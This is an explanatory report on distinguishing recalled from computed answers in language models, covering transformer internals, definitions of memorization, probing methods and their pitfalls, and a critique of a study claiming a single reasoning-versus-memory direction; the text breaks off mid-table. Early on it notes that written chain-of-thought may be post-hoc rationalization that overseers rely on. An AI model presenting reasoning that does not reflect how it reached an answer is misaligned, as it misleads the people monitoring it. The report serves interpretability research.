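# Telling a Recalled Answer from a Computed Answer Inside a Language Model

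## What it means to recall an answer and what it means to compute it

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. A model can reach a correct answer by recall or by computation, and the answer looks the same either way. Recall means retrieving a stored association between the question and the answer, much as most adults retrieve 7 × 8 = 56. Computation means forming intermediate results from the question and combining them, as most adults do with 47 + 48.

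A model's written explanation may also look the same whether it recalled the answer or computed it. Many current models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That text may be the working that produced the answer, or it may justify an answer the model had already reached, which researchers call post-hoc rationalization. The difference matters to people who monitor AI systems, because they read the written reasoning for signs of error or bad intent. Telling the cases apart usually means examining the numbers inside the model.

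### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that can range from hundreds of entries in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the parts of the model communicate. At first the vector encodes only the token. It then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each of which adds to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

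A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head assigns a weight to its own position and each earlier one, then copies a weighted mix of what it finds there into the current position. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward block) transforms the vector at one position without consulting the others. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the whole step, minus some details such as normalization, as

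$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what the attention heads contribute and $m^{(l)}$ is what the MLP block contributes. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those probabilities. One trip up the stack is a forward pass. The numbers that arise along the way are the model's activations.

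An active MLP block is not by itself a sign of recall, although the block can be read as a key-value memory. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this well-known reading. Each neuron has a key, a pattern it matches against the incoming vector, and a value, a vector it adds to the stream in proportion to the match. A key that responds to "Eiffel Tower" with a value that favours "Paris" would be a stored fact. But the same formula describes the block on every input, including when the model is adding numbers.

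A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in one pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass cannot in general carry out a search, where the number of steps depends on the input. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. A thousand tokens of reasoning take a thousand passes, and each pass can use the results already in the text. A single pass can still include more than one step. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey research in which early layers produce an intermediate result and later layers use it, all before the model writes a word. A model that answers immediately may therefore have computed the answer rather than recalled it.

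### Three definitions of recall

Much of the literature uses "memorization" for what this report calls recall, and authors mean different things by it. Three definitions matter, and an answer can count as memorized under one but not another.

One looks at what happens when somebody alters the question. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned this into a score. Their material was knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who does which. They count the puzzles that a model solves, subtract those that it still solves after a small change, and divide by the total:

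$$\text{LiMem} = \frac{\#\text{Correct} - \#\text{Consistently correct}}{\#\text{Total}}$$

A model that solves 90 out of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the change, has a memorization score of 0.5. Xie and colleagues further trained two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The scores reached about 0.5 on the training puzzles with eight characters. The training also raised accuracy on new puzzles, including puzzles with a different number of characters, so the models were memorizing and getting better at the task at the same time. A high score can also be misleading. When the researchers redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell to nearly zero and Llama3-8B's memorization score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty, in which case the high score isn't evidence of stored answers.

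Another definition concerns dependence on particular training examples. In Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, the score for a text $x$ is the average accuracy on $x$ of models that trained on it, minus the average accuracy of models that did not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \notin S}[M(A(S), x)]$$

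Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ measures how accurately that model predicts $x$ token by token. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. An odd announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. A formulaic article about stock options scored 0.04, because removing one copy leaves many near-duplicates in the training data. For the same reason, "Paris is the capital of France" should score close to zero, even though a model that completes it is surely using stored information.

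Training hundreds of large models in this way is too expensive, but researchers can estimate a related quantity. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions, which approximate how the probability of an output would change if one training document counted for more or less. They ranked 5 million training documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that were influential for one question about the slope of a line tended to be influential for other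 slope questions too, and some of the top-ranked ones showed the procedure in code or formulas. This is decent evidence that the models did not recall the mathematical answers whole. It does not show when the models reached those answers, because the study measured influence on the written steps and the answer together.

The remaining definition concerns the route to the answer inside the model. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Computing the answer means going through 1984, the unstated middle item, or bridge entity. But a model that has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same documents may connect them directly, without representing 1984. Yang and colleagues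 also warn of a simpler shortcut, in which the model outputs "United States" because it is a common answer to questions about countries. This is a guess that uses no information about Johansson, so showing that a model did not compute an answer does not quite establish that it recalled it.

The definitions can disagree about the same answer, as they do when a model names the capital of France. If the question is changed to Germany, the model correctly outputs Berlin, so it passes the alteration test. Removing one document from the training data doesn't change its answer either. Only the route definition classes the answer as recalled, which is clearly correct. The alteration test can also make the opposite error, because a model that adds digit by digit but makes mistakes on longer numbers will fail altered questions without having recalled any sum. Recall, in the sense of retrieving a stored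 link from question to answer, is a claim about the route. Altered questions and training data provide evidence about that route, but the quality of the evidence varies.

### Adding two numbers from 0 to 99

Even the route definition needs one more specification, as addition shows. There are 10,000 questions of the form a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. A model could store all 10,000 answers, or it could store the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. In the second case, it would answer 42 + 57 by looking up 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 and putting the two nines side by side.

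Suppose a model correctly adds pairs of numbers that never occurred in its training. It cannot be looking up whole sums, because its table would have no entries for these pairs, but it could be looking up digit sums. Whether it recalled an answer therefore depends on the unit considered. A model that adds 42 + 57 digit by digit computes 99, because it forms two intermediate results and combines them, but it recalls the answer to 4 + 5. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, call such stored pieces unit rules and accept that following a rule always involves some memory. For them, a model reasons by rule if it needs only a finite set of unit rules that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover.

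They also ran the experiment, training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a random 70% of these sums. It got all the others right, which fits the digit table. Then they held out a single block, the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. GPT-2 now trained on more than 95% of the sums, but it failed in the middle of the block while succeeding near the edges. A digit table with a carrying rule would have worked throughout the block, so GPT-2 had apparently been relying on neighbouring sums, a third method that the random split could not reveal.

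When Hu and colleagues trained the model to write out its working digit by digit, the failures moved. It now managed 42 + 43 and failed on 47 + 48. The second sum requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every example with that step was inside the missing block. A general carrying rule would add the 1 to any digit sum. This model seems to have stored each digit pair with a carry as a separate item, which makes for a table of up to 200 entries and no rule. The unit had shrunk from a neighbourhood of sums to a single written step, but something was still being looked up. (How larger, general-purpose models add is a separate empirical matter.)

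### Why behaviour leaves the matter open

Because the inside of a model is hard to read, most researchers have started by studying its behaviour, mostly by altering the questions it is given. The best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was on the high side of the spread across variants, as you would expect if some originals had leaked into the training data. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, though, the drop from originals to variants was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

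Those models were from 2024. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no drop in accuracy on fresh GSM8K variants. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, mean accuracy fell from 84.46% on the original problems to 70.25% on variants, and every model did worse. The drop was half as large for problems from the 2025 competition, which had been in circulation for less time, and accuracy barely changed on an equally hard but less widely used set. This pattern is difficult to explain unless the models were already familiar with the original problems.

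Cheng and colleagues examine two failures in which the model reused part of the original problem's solution, in one case a square grid, on an input where it no longer applied. The familiar material it had retained was part of a method, more than a digit sum but less than a full answer. The model still solved most of the new problems. Cheng and colleagues note that confirming contamination would require the training data, which only the developers have.

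A drop in accuracy can also have causes unrelated to stored answers. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the entities in a document with fictitious ones and questioned nine models about it. All nine did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement, although they were supposed to work from the document. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical text distortions to AIME problems, and some open-weight models lost more than half their accuracy, partly because the odd formatting broke up the tokens. If a model fails because it cannot parse the distorted problem, the failure is little evidence of how it solved the original.

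A more basic difficulty with altered questions is that a model might recall the answer to the famous version and compute the answer to the variant. It would then pass every test of this kind. These tests show whether a model can compute answers of a certain type, but not whether it computed the answer to the original question.

When a problem is changed, the most informative wrong answer is the one that was right before the change. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) builds a test on this idea. Some models solved grade-school problems correctly even after the researchers removed all the written reasoning, so they might have worked out the answers silently or memorized them. The test pairs small edits that change a problem's meaning with paraphrases that preserve it. A model that relies on memory should tend to keep the old answer after an edit and may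 fail on a paraphrase, whereas a model that reasons should update its answer after the edit and still solve the paraphrase.

### When the answer was settled and how the model obtained it

The models in that study had their answers before they wrote any reasoning, but this timing doesn't tell us whether they recalled or computed those answers. A model can do either one before it starts writing or while it writes. Discussions of rationalization often confuse when a model reached its answer with how it did so, as if an early answer had to be a remembered one.

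| | Recalled | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled before the written reasoning** | Asked for the world's tallest mountain, the model retrieves "Everest", then writes a comparison of several peaks. | Given (7 − 4) × 7, the model forms 3 and then 21 within one forward pass, then writes out the two steps. |
| **Settled during the written reasoning** | The model restates an oddly worded competition problem in its usual form, and the restatement triggers a stored answer. | The model writes down the name of a person's spouse, and only then can it find the spouse's birthplace. |

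The spouse example comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), in which models learned invented facts separately, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a place called Showing. The models could often combine two such facts in writing when they could not do so silently. The paper speculates that training on the marriage teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, in a form that may not serve as the input for a second lookup. Once the model writes "Hay", the name becomes an ordinary input token, so the written reasoning helps produce the answer.

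In both cases in the upper row, the visible reasoning does not help produce the answer. This is true even in the arithmetic example. The written steps may match the silent ones exactly, 3 and then 21, but they are still post-hoc because the model had 21 before it wrote them. Proof that a model computed its answer therefore does not establish that the visible reasoning produced it. In late recall, the restatement helps bring up the answer, but any derivation the model adds afterwards is rationalization in the full sense.

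Suppose a researcher establishes that a model's answer of 21 was fixed before it wrote its first word. The case then belongs in the upper row of the table. To decide between the columns, the researcher would need to find the 3 and show that the 21 depended on it.

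## Probes: what it shows that an answer can be read from the activations

The usual tool for finding the 3 is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, researchers call the information decodable. Probes take little compute to train and succeed very often. Their frequent success is part of the problem, because a probe may read 21 whether the model recalled it, computed it, or has not reached it at all.

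### Building a probe

For example, a researcher might run the model on several thousand questions of the form (a − b) × c and save the residual stream at one layer and one position, such as layer 20 at the equals sign. The researcher then labels each saved vector, perhaps with 1 if the correct answer is above 20 and 0 otherwise. A classifier, called a probe, is trained on most of the vectors and tested on the rest, without changing the model. Researchers often repeat this at several layers, training a new probe at each, to see where the information becomes readable.

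The simplest classifier takes the average of the vectors with label 1 (the set $P$) and subtracts the average of those with label 0 (the set $N$):

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_i$$

The difference-of-means direction $d$ gives a new vector $h$ the score $d^\top h$. The vector is then classified by whether its score falls above or below a cut-off halfway between the average scores of the two classes.

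Logistic regression is the more common choice. It learns a weight for every entry of the vector, plus a constant $b$, and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of the $i$-th vector. The first part is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, and the $\lambda$ term discourages large weights. With more than two possible labels, each label gets its own weights and the highest score wins.

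Logistic regression and the difference of means can produce different directions from the same data. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the classes, so its weights also cancel out noise and overlapping features. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which probed models for whether a statement is true, found that difference-of-means directions classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression directions but had more influence on the models' output. Two probes can therefore be equally accurate even when only one has found a direction that strongly affects the output.

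Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) illustrate the whole procedure in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write step-by-step solutions to questions from 25 tasks, then copied the vector behind each written token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each vector by whether the second run gave the correct answer, which happened for 17% of the vectors on average. Accuracy would be misleading here because a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. They instead report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random vector that led to a correct answer above a random one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

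The probes averaged 0.84. They scored 0.88 on multistep arithmetic, although the model got only 0.4% of those questions right without written reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas also put all the vectors from each question in either the training set or the test set. Vectors from a single chain of reasoning resemble each other, so a random split would have tested the probe on near-copies of its training data.

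### Reading activations without training a classifier

A model already contains a device for turning vectors into words. After the last layer, it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same step to an earlier layer (again leaving out normalization):

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, h^{(l)}\big)$$

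The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which show what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The method works because all the layers add to the same stream, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods. If 21 has the highest probability with seven layers to go, the stream already favours 21 as an output.

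The logit lens works poorly in early layers. The tuned lens improves on it by first passing the vector through a fitted linear map that makes it resemble a last-layer vector. Fitting the map takes some training but no labels. Both methods detect tokens the model might output, in the format it uses for output, so they could miss an intermediate result in another format.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe a vector in words. The method runs a model on one text and saves a vector. It then runs the model on a second text containing a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x", and replaces the vector at x with the saved one. The model continues the text with an answer. With a prompt that asks for descriptions, the method shows how the model processes a name across layers. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", vectors from the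 first two layers produced a description of Wales, the vector from layer 4 produced a royal title, and the vector from layer 6 produced Diana.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Patchscopes did significantly better than logistic probes on six of the 12 kinds of fact tested. For the CEOs of companies, it scored 47.8% and the probe scored 5.0%. The scoring favored Patchscopes, which got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens for any choice of target layer. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe.

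A bigger problem for separating recall from computation is that the second run can add information that wasn't in the copied vector, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If a vector for "United States" goes in and "New York City" comes out, the model may have looked up the city during the second run.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show that this happens in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On six of the same kinds of fact, Patchscopes averaged 38% with Llama 3.1 8B, but the same model scored 64% when given the original text and no activations. In another experiment, they trained a reader model on facts about invented people and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on those facts. Patchscopes still produced the facts the reader had been trained on 24% to 50% of the time, depending on the type of fact. Some of these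 matches may be luck, since Patchscopes gets a try at every layer, but the rest can only have come from the reader.

### Why the answer is always in there

The same difficulty affects every kind of probe, for a reason that has little to do with language models in particular. Suppose each question $Q$ has one correct answer $A$, so that $A = g(Q)$ for some function $g$. The activations at a given layer are also a function of the question, $h = f(Q)$. If no two questions produce the same activations, the question can in principle be worked out from them, and the answer with it:

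$$A = g\big(f^{-1}(h)\big)$$

The activations for (7 − 4) × 7 determine the number 21 from the first layer, before the model has done any arithmetic, in the same way that the printed question does. Similarly, the activations for "the capital of France" determine Paris to someone who can look it up in an atlas.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) express this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a sentence can lose information about its label but cannot add any, so the activations $h$ hold at most as much information about the label $A$ as the sentence $Q$ does. If each sentence has its own activations, the two amounts are equal, and $I(A;h) = I(A;Q)$. They argue that, in this sense, a perfect probe would teach you only about language and not about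 the model.

Their assumption that activations are unique was only a plausible guess in 2020. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved it for GPT-type transformers. Under mild conditions, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same vector at the last position. The researchers found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructed 100 prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small without a wrong token. The algorithm needed the vectors at every position, although the proof implies that the last one is enough in principle.

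A probe therefore measures how easily somebody can extract the answer. Pimentel and colleagues called this "ease of extraction" and said that the field had no rigorous definition of it. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), made it depend on how much data the probe gets. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also treats decodability as a matter of degree, which varies with the amount of training data and the complexity of the probe.

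A probe at the equals sign is a partial exception, because the vector there initially encodes only an equals sign. If the probe reads 21 from that position at layer 15, the result shows that attention heads have moved information there from the numbers. But the heads may have moved 7, 4 and 7 separately, with the probe computing 21 from them.

Even a result that a probe extracts easily can be present in the residual stream without affecting the model's output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also distinguishes what a probe can decode from what the model relies on. To test reliance, researchers have to change the activations, for instance by removing the direction that the probe found and checking whether performance drops.

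### Can a linear probe do the work itself?

Many researchers defend probes by keeping them simple. A linear probe, such as logistic regression, only takes a weighted sum of the activations. These researchers argue that if a probe this simple can read 95 from the activations after the model is given 47 + 48, the model must have done the addition.

Unfortunately, adding is exactly what a weighted sum does. Suppose the vector at the equals sign contains one component for 47 and another for 48, and the model has not combined them. A linear probe can weight each component by the number it stands for and obtain 95. It can even do this as a classifier that chooses among all the possible sums. Let the score for a candidate $s$ be

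$$2s(a+b) - s^2 = (a+b)^2 - (a+b-s)^2$$

The left side is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a constant, which a linear probe can learn. The right side is highest when $s = a + b$. The probe therefore picks the correct sum every time, even though $a$ and $b$ had not been added before the probe read them.

A linear probe proves more when it reads other targets, such as whether the sum is odd or even. No single weighted sum of the two components can separate odd sums from even ones, because whether 47 makes the result odd or even depends on the other number. A linear probe with one cut-off could therefore separate them only if the model had already combined the numbers.

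A linear probe can also retrieve answers itself. Because an activation vector has thousands of entries, the probe can learn an arbitrary answer for each of many words, provided it can tell the words apart, which it usually can. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), the identity of the input token becomes harder to read with depth, but partly recovers in later layers before fading again near the end.

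A better argument for linear probes is based on how the model reads its own activations. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that attention heads and the final conversion into tokens both read from the residual stream through linear maps. Information that a linear probe can read is thus in a format that later parts of the model could use. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they do use it. A linear probe can also miss information that the activations hold in a form it can't read. When Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage to divide modulo 97, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%.

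### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers can measure how much a probe is able to memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were reading parts of speech out of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Cat" might always be a verb. The model has no reason to represent such labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies:

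$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Their accuracies on the real task are almost the same. Both probes memorized a lot, but the one with a hidden layer could have produced almost all of its score by remembering words.

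In an invented example closer to questions of recall, a researcher asks a model about 50 countries, using 20 phrasings for each, and trains a probe to read the country's continent from five options. The researcher trains the probe on 16 of the phrasings and tests it on the other four, where it gets 96% right. In the control task, each country is given a random continent, so France may be labelled as Asia in every phrasing. A probe of the same design gets 88% on this task, so its selectivity is 8 points. A smaller probe gets 93% on the real continents and 35% on the random ones, so its selectivity is 58 points. Although the smaller probe is slightly less accurate, its result is much better evidence that the activations group countries by continent.

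Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In the ELMo experiments, probes on the first layer were more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer had easier access to the identity of each word and used it as a shortcut.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorizing, even though memorizing is a normal part of knowing a language. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure information, but weaker if the question is whether the lookup table is in the model or in the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Its prompt-based probe did well on random labels (74.48%) and so looked unselective, although other tests in the same study suggested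 the opposite. Using selectivity means assuming that all success on random labels is due to the probe, but activations that make words easy to recognize also help.

Researchers still use control tasks despite these criticisms. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran them in 2026, and a survey from the same year, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's capacity. However, some random-label controls don't test that capacity. Some studies shuffle the labels of individual training examples, so that the same word gets different labels. Any probe then falls to chance on new examples, however good it is at memorizing.

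### Unfamiliar entities and text-only baselines

In the invented example, the probe had seen every country during training. Suppose the researcher instead trains it on 40 countries and tests it on the other ten. Accuracy on the randomly assigned continents must fall to about 20%, because the training data contains no information about which continent a new country was assigned. If accuracy on the real continents is still 70%, the probe has found something that countries on the same continent have in common.

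A probe can score poorly on this kind of split. Li and colleagues taught a model facts about 200 invented people, trained a logistic probe on 160 of them and tested it on the remaining 40. Accuracy was between 18% and 38%, depending on the fact, even though the model had learned the facts. Evidently, a linear probe can hardly read some facts a model has learned when they concern people outside the probe's training set.

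The countries might also have spelling in common, and a classifier that sees only letters can learn that names ending in "-stan" are usually Asian. A text-only baseline tests for this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the standard construction, which trains the same classifier on word counts instead of activations. The study probed for unsafe prompts and also tried sequences of three to five characters, which were the strongest text-only version. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a probe is evidence about the inside of a model only if it beats both a text classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

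A probe can be only modestly more accurate than a classifier that sees just the input words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed a model for which of ten emotions a description expressed. The best probe, at layer 11, got 63.6%, where guessing would give 10%. A classifier using only the words got 54.6%. A probe on the initial token vectors, before any layer had acted, got 54.5%, so the layers improved the probe's accuracy by about nine points.

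Even when a probe on the activations clearly outperforms a baseline that uses word counts, the result proves less than it seems to, because word counts cannot store the world's capitals or multiply, while a model that answers correctly must make the answer readable somewhere. The language model that Li and colleagues used as their text-only baseline is harder to beat because it contains knowledge of its own.

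### Choosing something other than the answer to probe for

Suppose a probe passes all these checks and reads 21 at the equals sign. We would expect this whether the model recalled the answer or computed it. The model is about to output 21, and it chooses its output by applying a linear map to the last layer, so the answer must be linearly readable by that layer at the latest. Being able to read the inputs from the activations doesn't help much either, because a model has to represent the question even to recall its answer.

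| Target of the probe | If the model recalled 21 | If the model computed 21 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, 21 | Readable by the last layer | Readable by the last layer |
| The inputs 7, 4 and 7 | Readable | Readable |
| The intermediate result, 3 | No easier to read than in questions that do not need it | Easier to read than in questions that do not need it |
| The order of 3 and 21 | No particular order | 3 first, then 21 |

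Whether 21 appears in an early or late layer doesn't reliably show whether the model recalled or computed it, because retrieval can also take several layers. In the Patchscopes example, the model took six layers to identify Diana.

An answer probe can't settle whether a model's written reasoning is a post-hoc rationalization either. If the probe reads 21 before the model has written any reasoning, the model may already have reached that answer, or the probe may have combined parts of the answer that the model had not yet combined itself.

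The intermediate result is a more useful target, but it needs its own control. A linear probe can do the subtraction itself, because 7 − 4 is a weighted sum. Testing the probe on new pairs of numbers would not reveal this, since a probe that subtracts will also get new pairs right. A better test is to compare with questions that have the same numbers in the same places but don't require the difference, such as (7 + 4) × 7. If the 3 is equally readable there, finding it in the original question is only weak evidence of how the model got 21.

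The order in which the values appear is further evidence, because a model that computes 21 from 3 must have the 3 first. Researchers look for the same order in two-fact questions, where the bridge entity should appear before the answer. But if there are ten possible differences and dozens of possible products, a probe will read the difference more easily from the same amount of data, and the difference may seem to appear earlier in layer-by-layer curves for that reason alone. A model could also compute the 3 without using it and retrieve 21 from memory. To rule that out, a researcher would have to change the 3 inside the model and see whether the 21 changes with it.

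## Cases in which probes misled researchers

Later tests narrowed or overturned several conclusions that researchers had drawn from probes. In most of these cases, the probe was accurate, but researchers misinterpreted what its accuracy meant. The most relevant case involves a direction that seemed to show whether a model was reasoning or remembering.

### One direction for reasoning and memory

Hong and colleagues looked for a single direction in the residual stream that separates questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring memory. They studied four model families (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B), each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each question, they saved the vector at the last token before the model's answer. They then computed a difference-of-means direction by subtracting the mean vector for memory questions from the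 mean vector for reasoning questions.

Hong and colleagues gave some datasets a single label. They counted GSM8K and a multilingual version of it as reasoning. They counted PopQA, a set of short factual questions, as memory, along with the humanities part of a Chinese exam benchmark. MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each, contains both kinds, so they had GPT-4o score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning) and labeled those above 0.5 as reasoning.

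The two groups separated clearly in all four families. A question's position along the direction correlated with its GPT-4o score (rank correlation 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B). Programming problems, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

Hong and colleagues next tested whether the direction affects what the models do. They added a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction $r$ to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered:

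$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

This is a form of steering, and it raised accuracy (in %) on almost every benchmark. These are the results for the base models on three of the six:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | MMLU-Pro, memory part | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
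| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The researchers concluded that the direction controls whether the model reasons or recalls an answer from memory. If so, anyone with access to the activations could check which side of the boundary a question falls on and tell, before the model wrote anything, whether it was about to reason or recall.

The steering gains are weaker evidence for this than they look. Hong and colleagues chose the sign of the steering coefficient $\alpha$ by question type, positive for reasoning questions and negative for memory questions, and tuned its size on validation sets, so the gains depend partly on the labels. They also compared the steered model with the unsteered model, not with a model steered in another direction tuned the same way. The gains do show that the direction influences performance, but a direction that represented "this is a maths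 problem" could plausibly produce them too, for example by making a base model more likely to write out its steps.

Another of their results has a similar weakness. They collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction disagreed with the GPT-4o score. Pushing the activations to the side that matched the score raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because they had selected only wrong answers, and random guessing among ten options would have scored about 10%.

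### What the labels measured

The instructions to GPT-4o tie the labels to the wording of the questions. GPT-4o must add 0.5 if a question contains numbers or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for unit conversions, so one number and one calculation are enough to make it a reasoning question. A score of 0 covers both factual recall and inference in the humanities. One worked example, a legal question about whether a building's owner must compensate an injured neighbour, is described as taking several steps of reasoning but is scored 0.35, which would put it in the memory group. The labels therefore partly separate questions with numbers from questions without them, and science from the humanities.

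Even perfect labels would describe the question, not how the model answers it. A model can recall the answer to a reasoning question if the question was in its training data, and Hong and colleagues suspect that this happened with GSM8K. When they pushed the models towards memory, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on the originals. A very small push even improved accuracy on the originals slightly. This is their most direct evidence about how the models reached their answers, although any disturbance might lower accuracy more on a harder test. It also creates a problem for their interpretation, because GSM8K questions mostly fell on the reasoning side of the boundary. If the models recalled many of those answers, a question's position doesn't reveal how the model got its answer.

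Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how far wording alone can explain a separation of this kind. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model than those of Hong and colleagues, and began by comparing PopQA with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that Hong and colleagues did not use. Because the mathematics problems are usually much longer, a classifier given only each prompt's token count could tell the two datasets apart with about 96.5% accuracy. A probe could have done the same without detecting anything about reasoning.

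Nabi then tried to remove the difference in length. Pairing each problem with a factual question of nearly the same length left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe with 1,024 weights. Nabi therefore added GSM8K to the reasoning set and TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, to the factual set, and matched the two sets' length distributions in bins of ten tokens. This produced 200 questions of each kind.

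| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 64.75% | 0.665 |
| Word counts | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Difference-of-means direction, best layer | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Full logistic probe, best layer | 99.75% | 1.000 |

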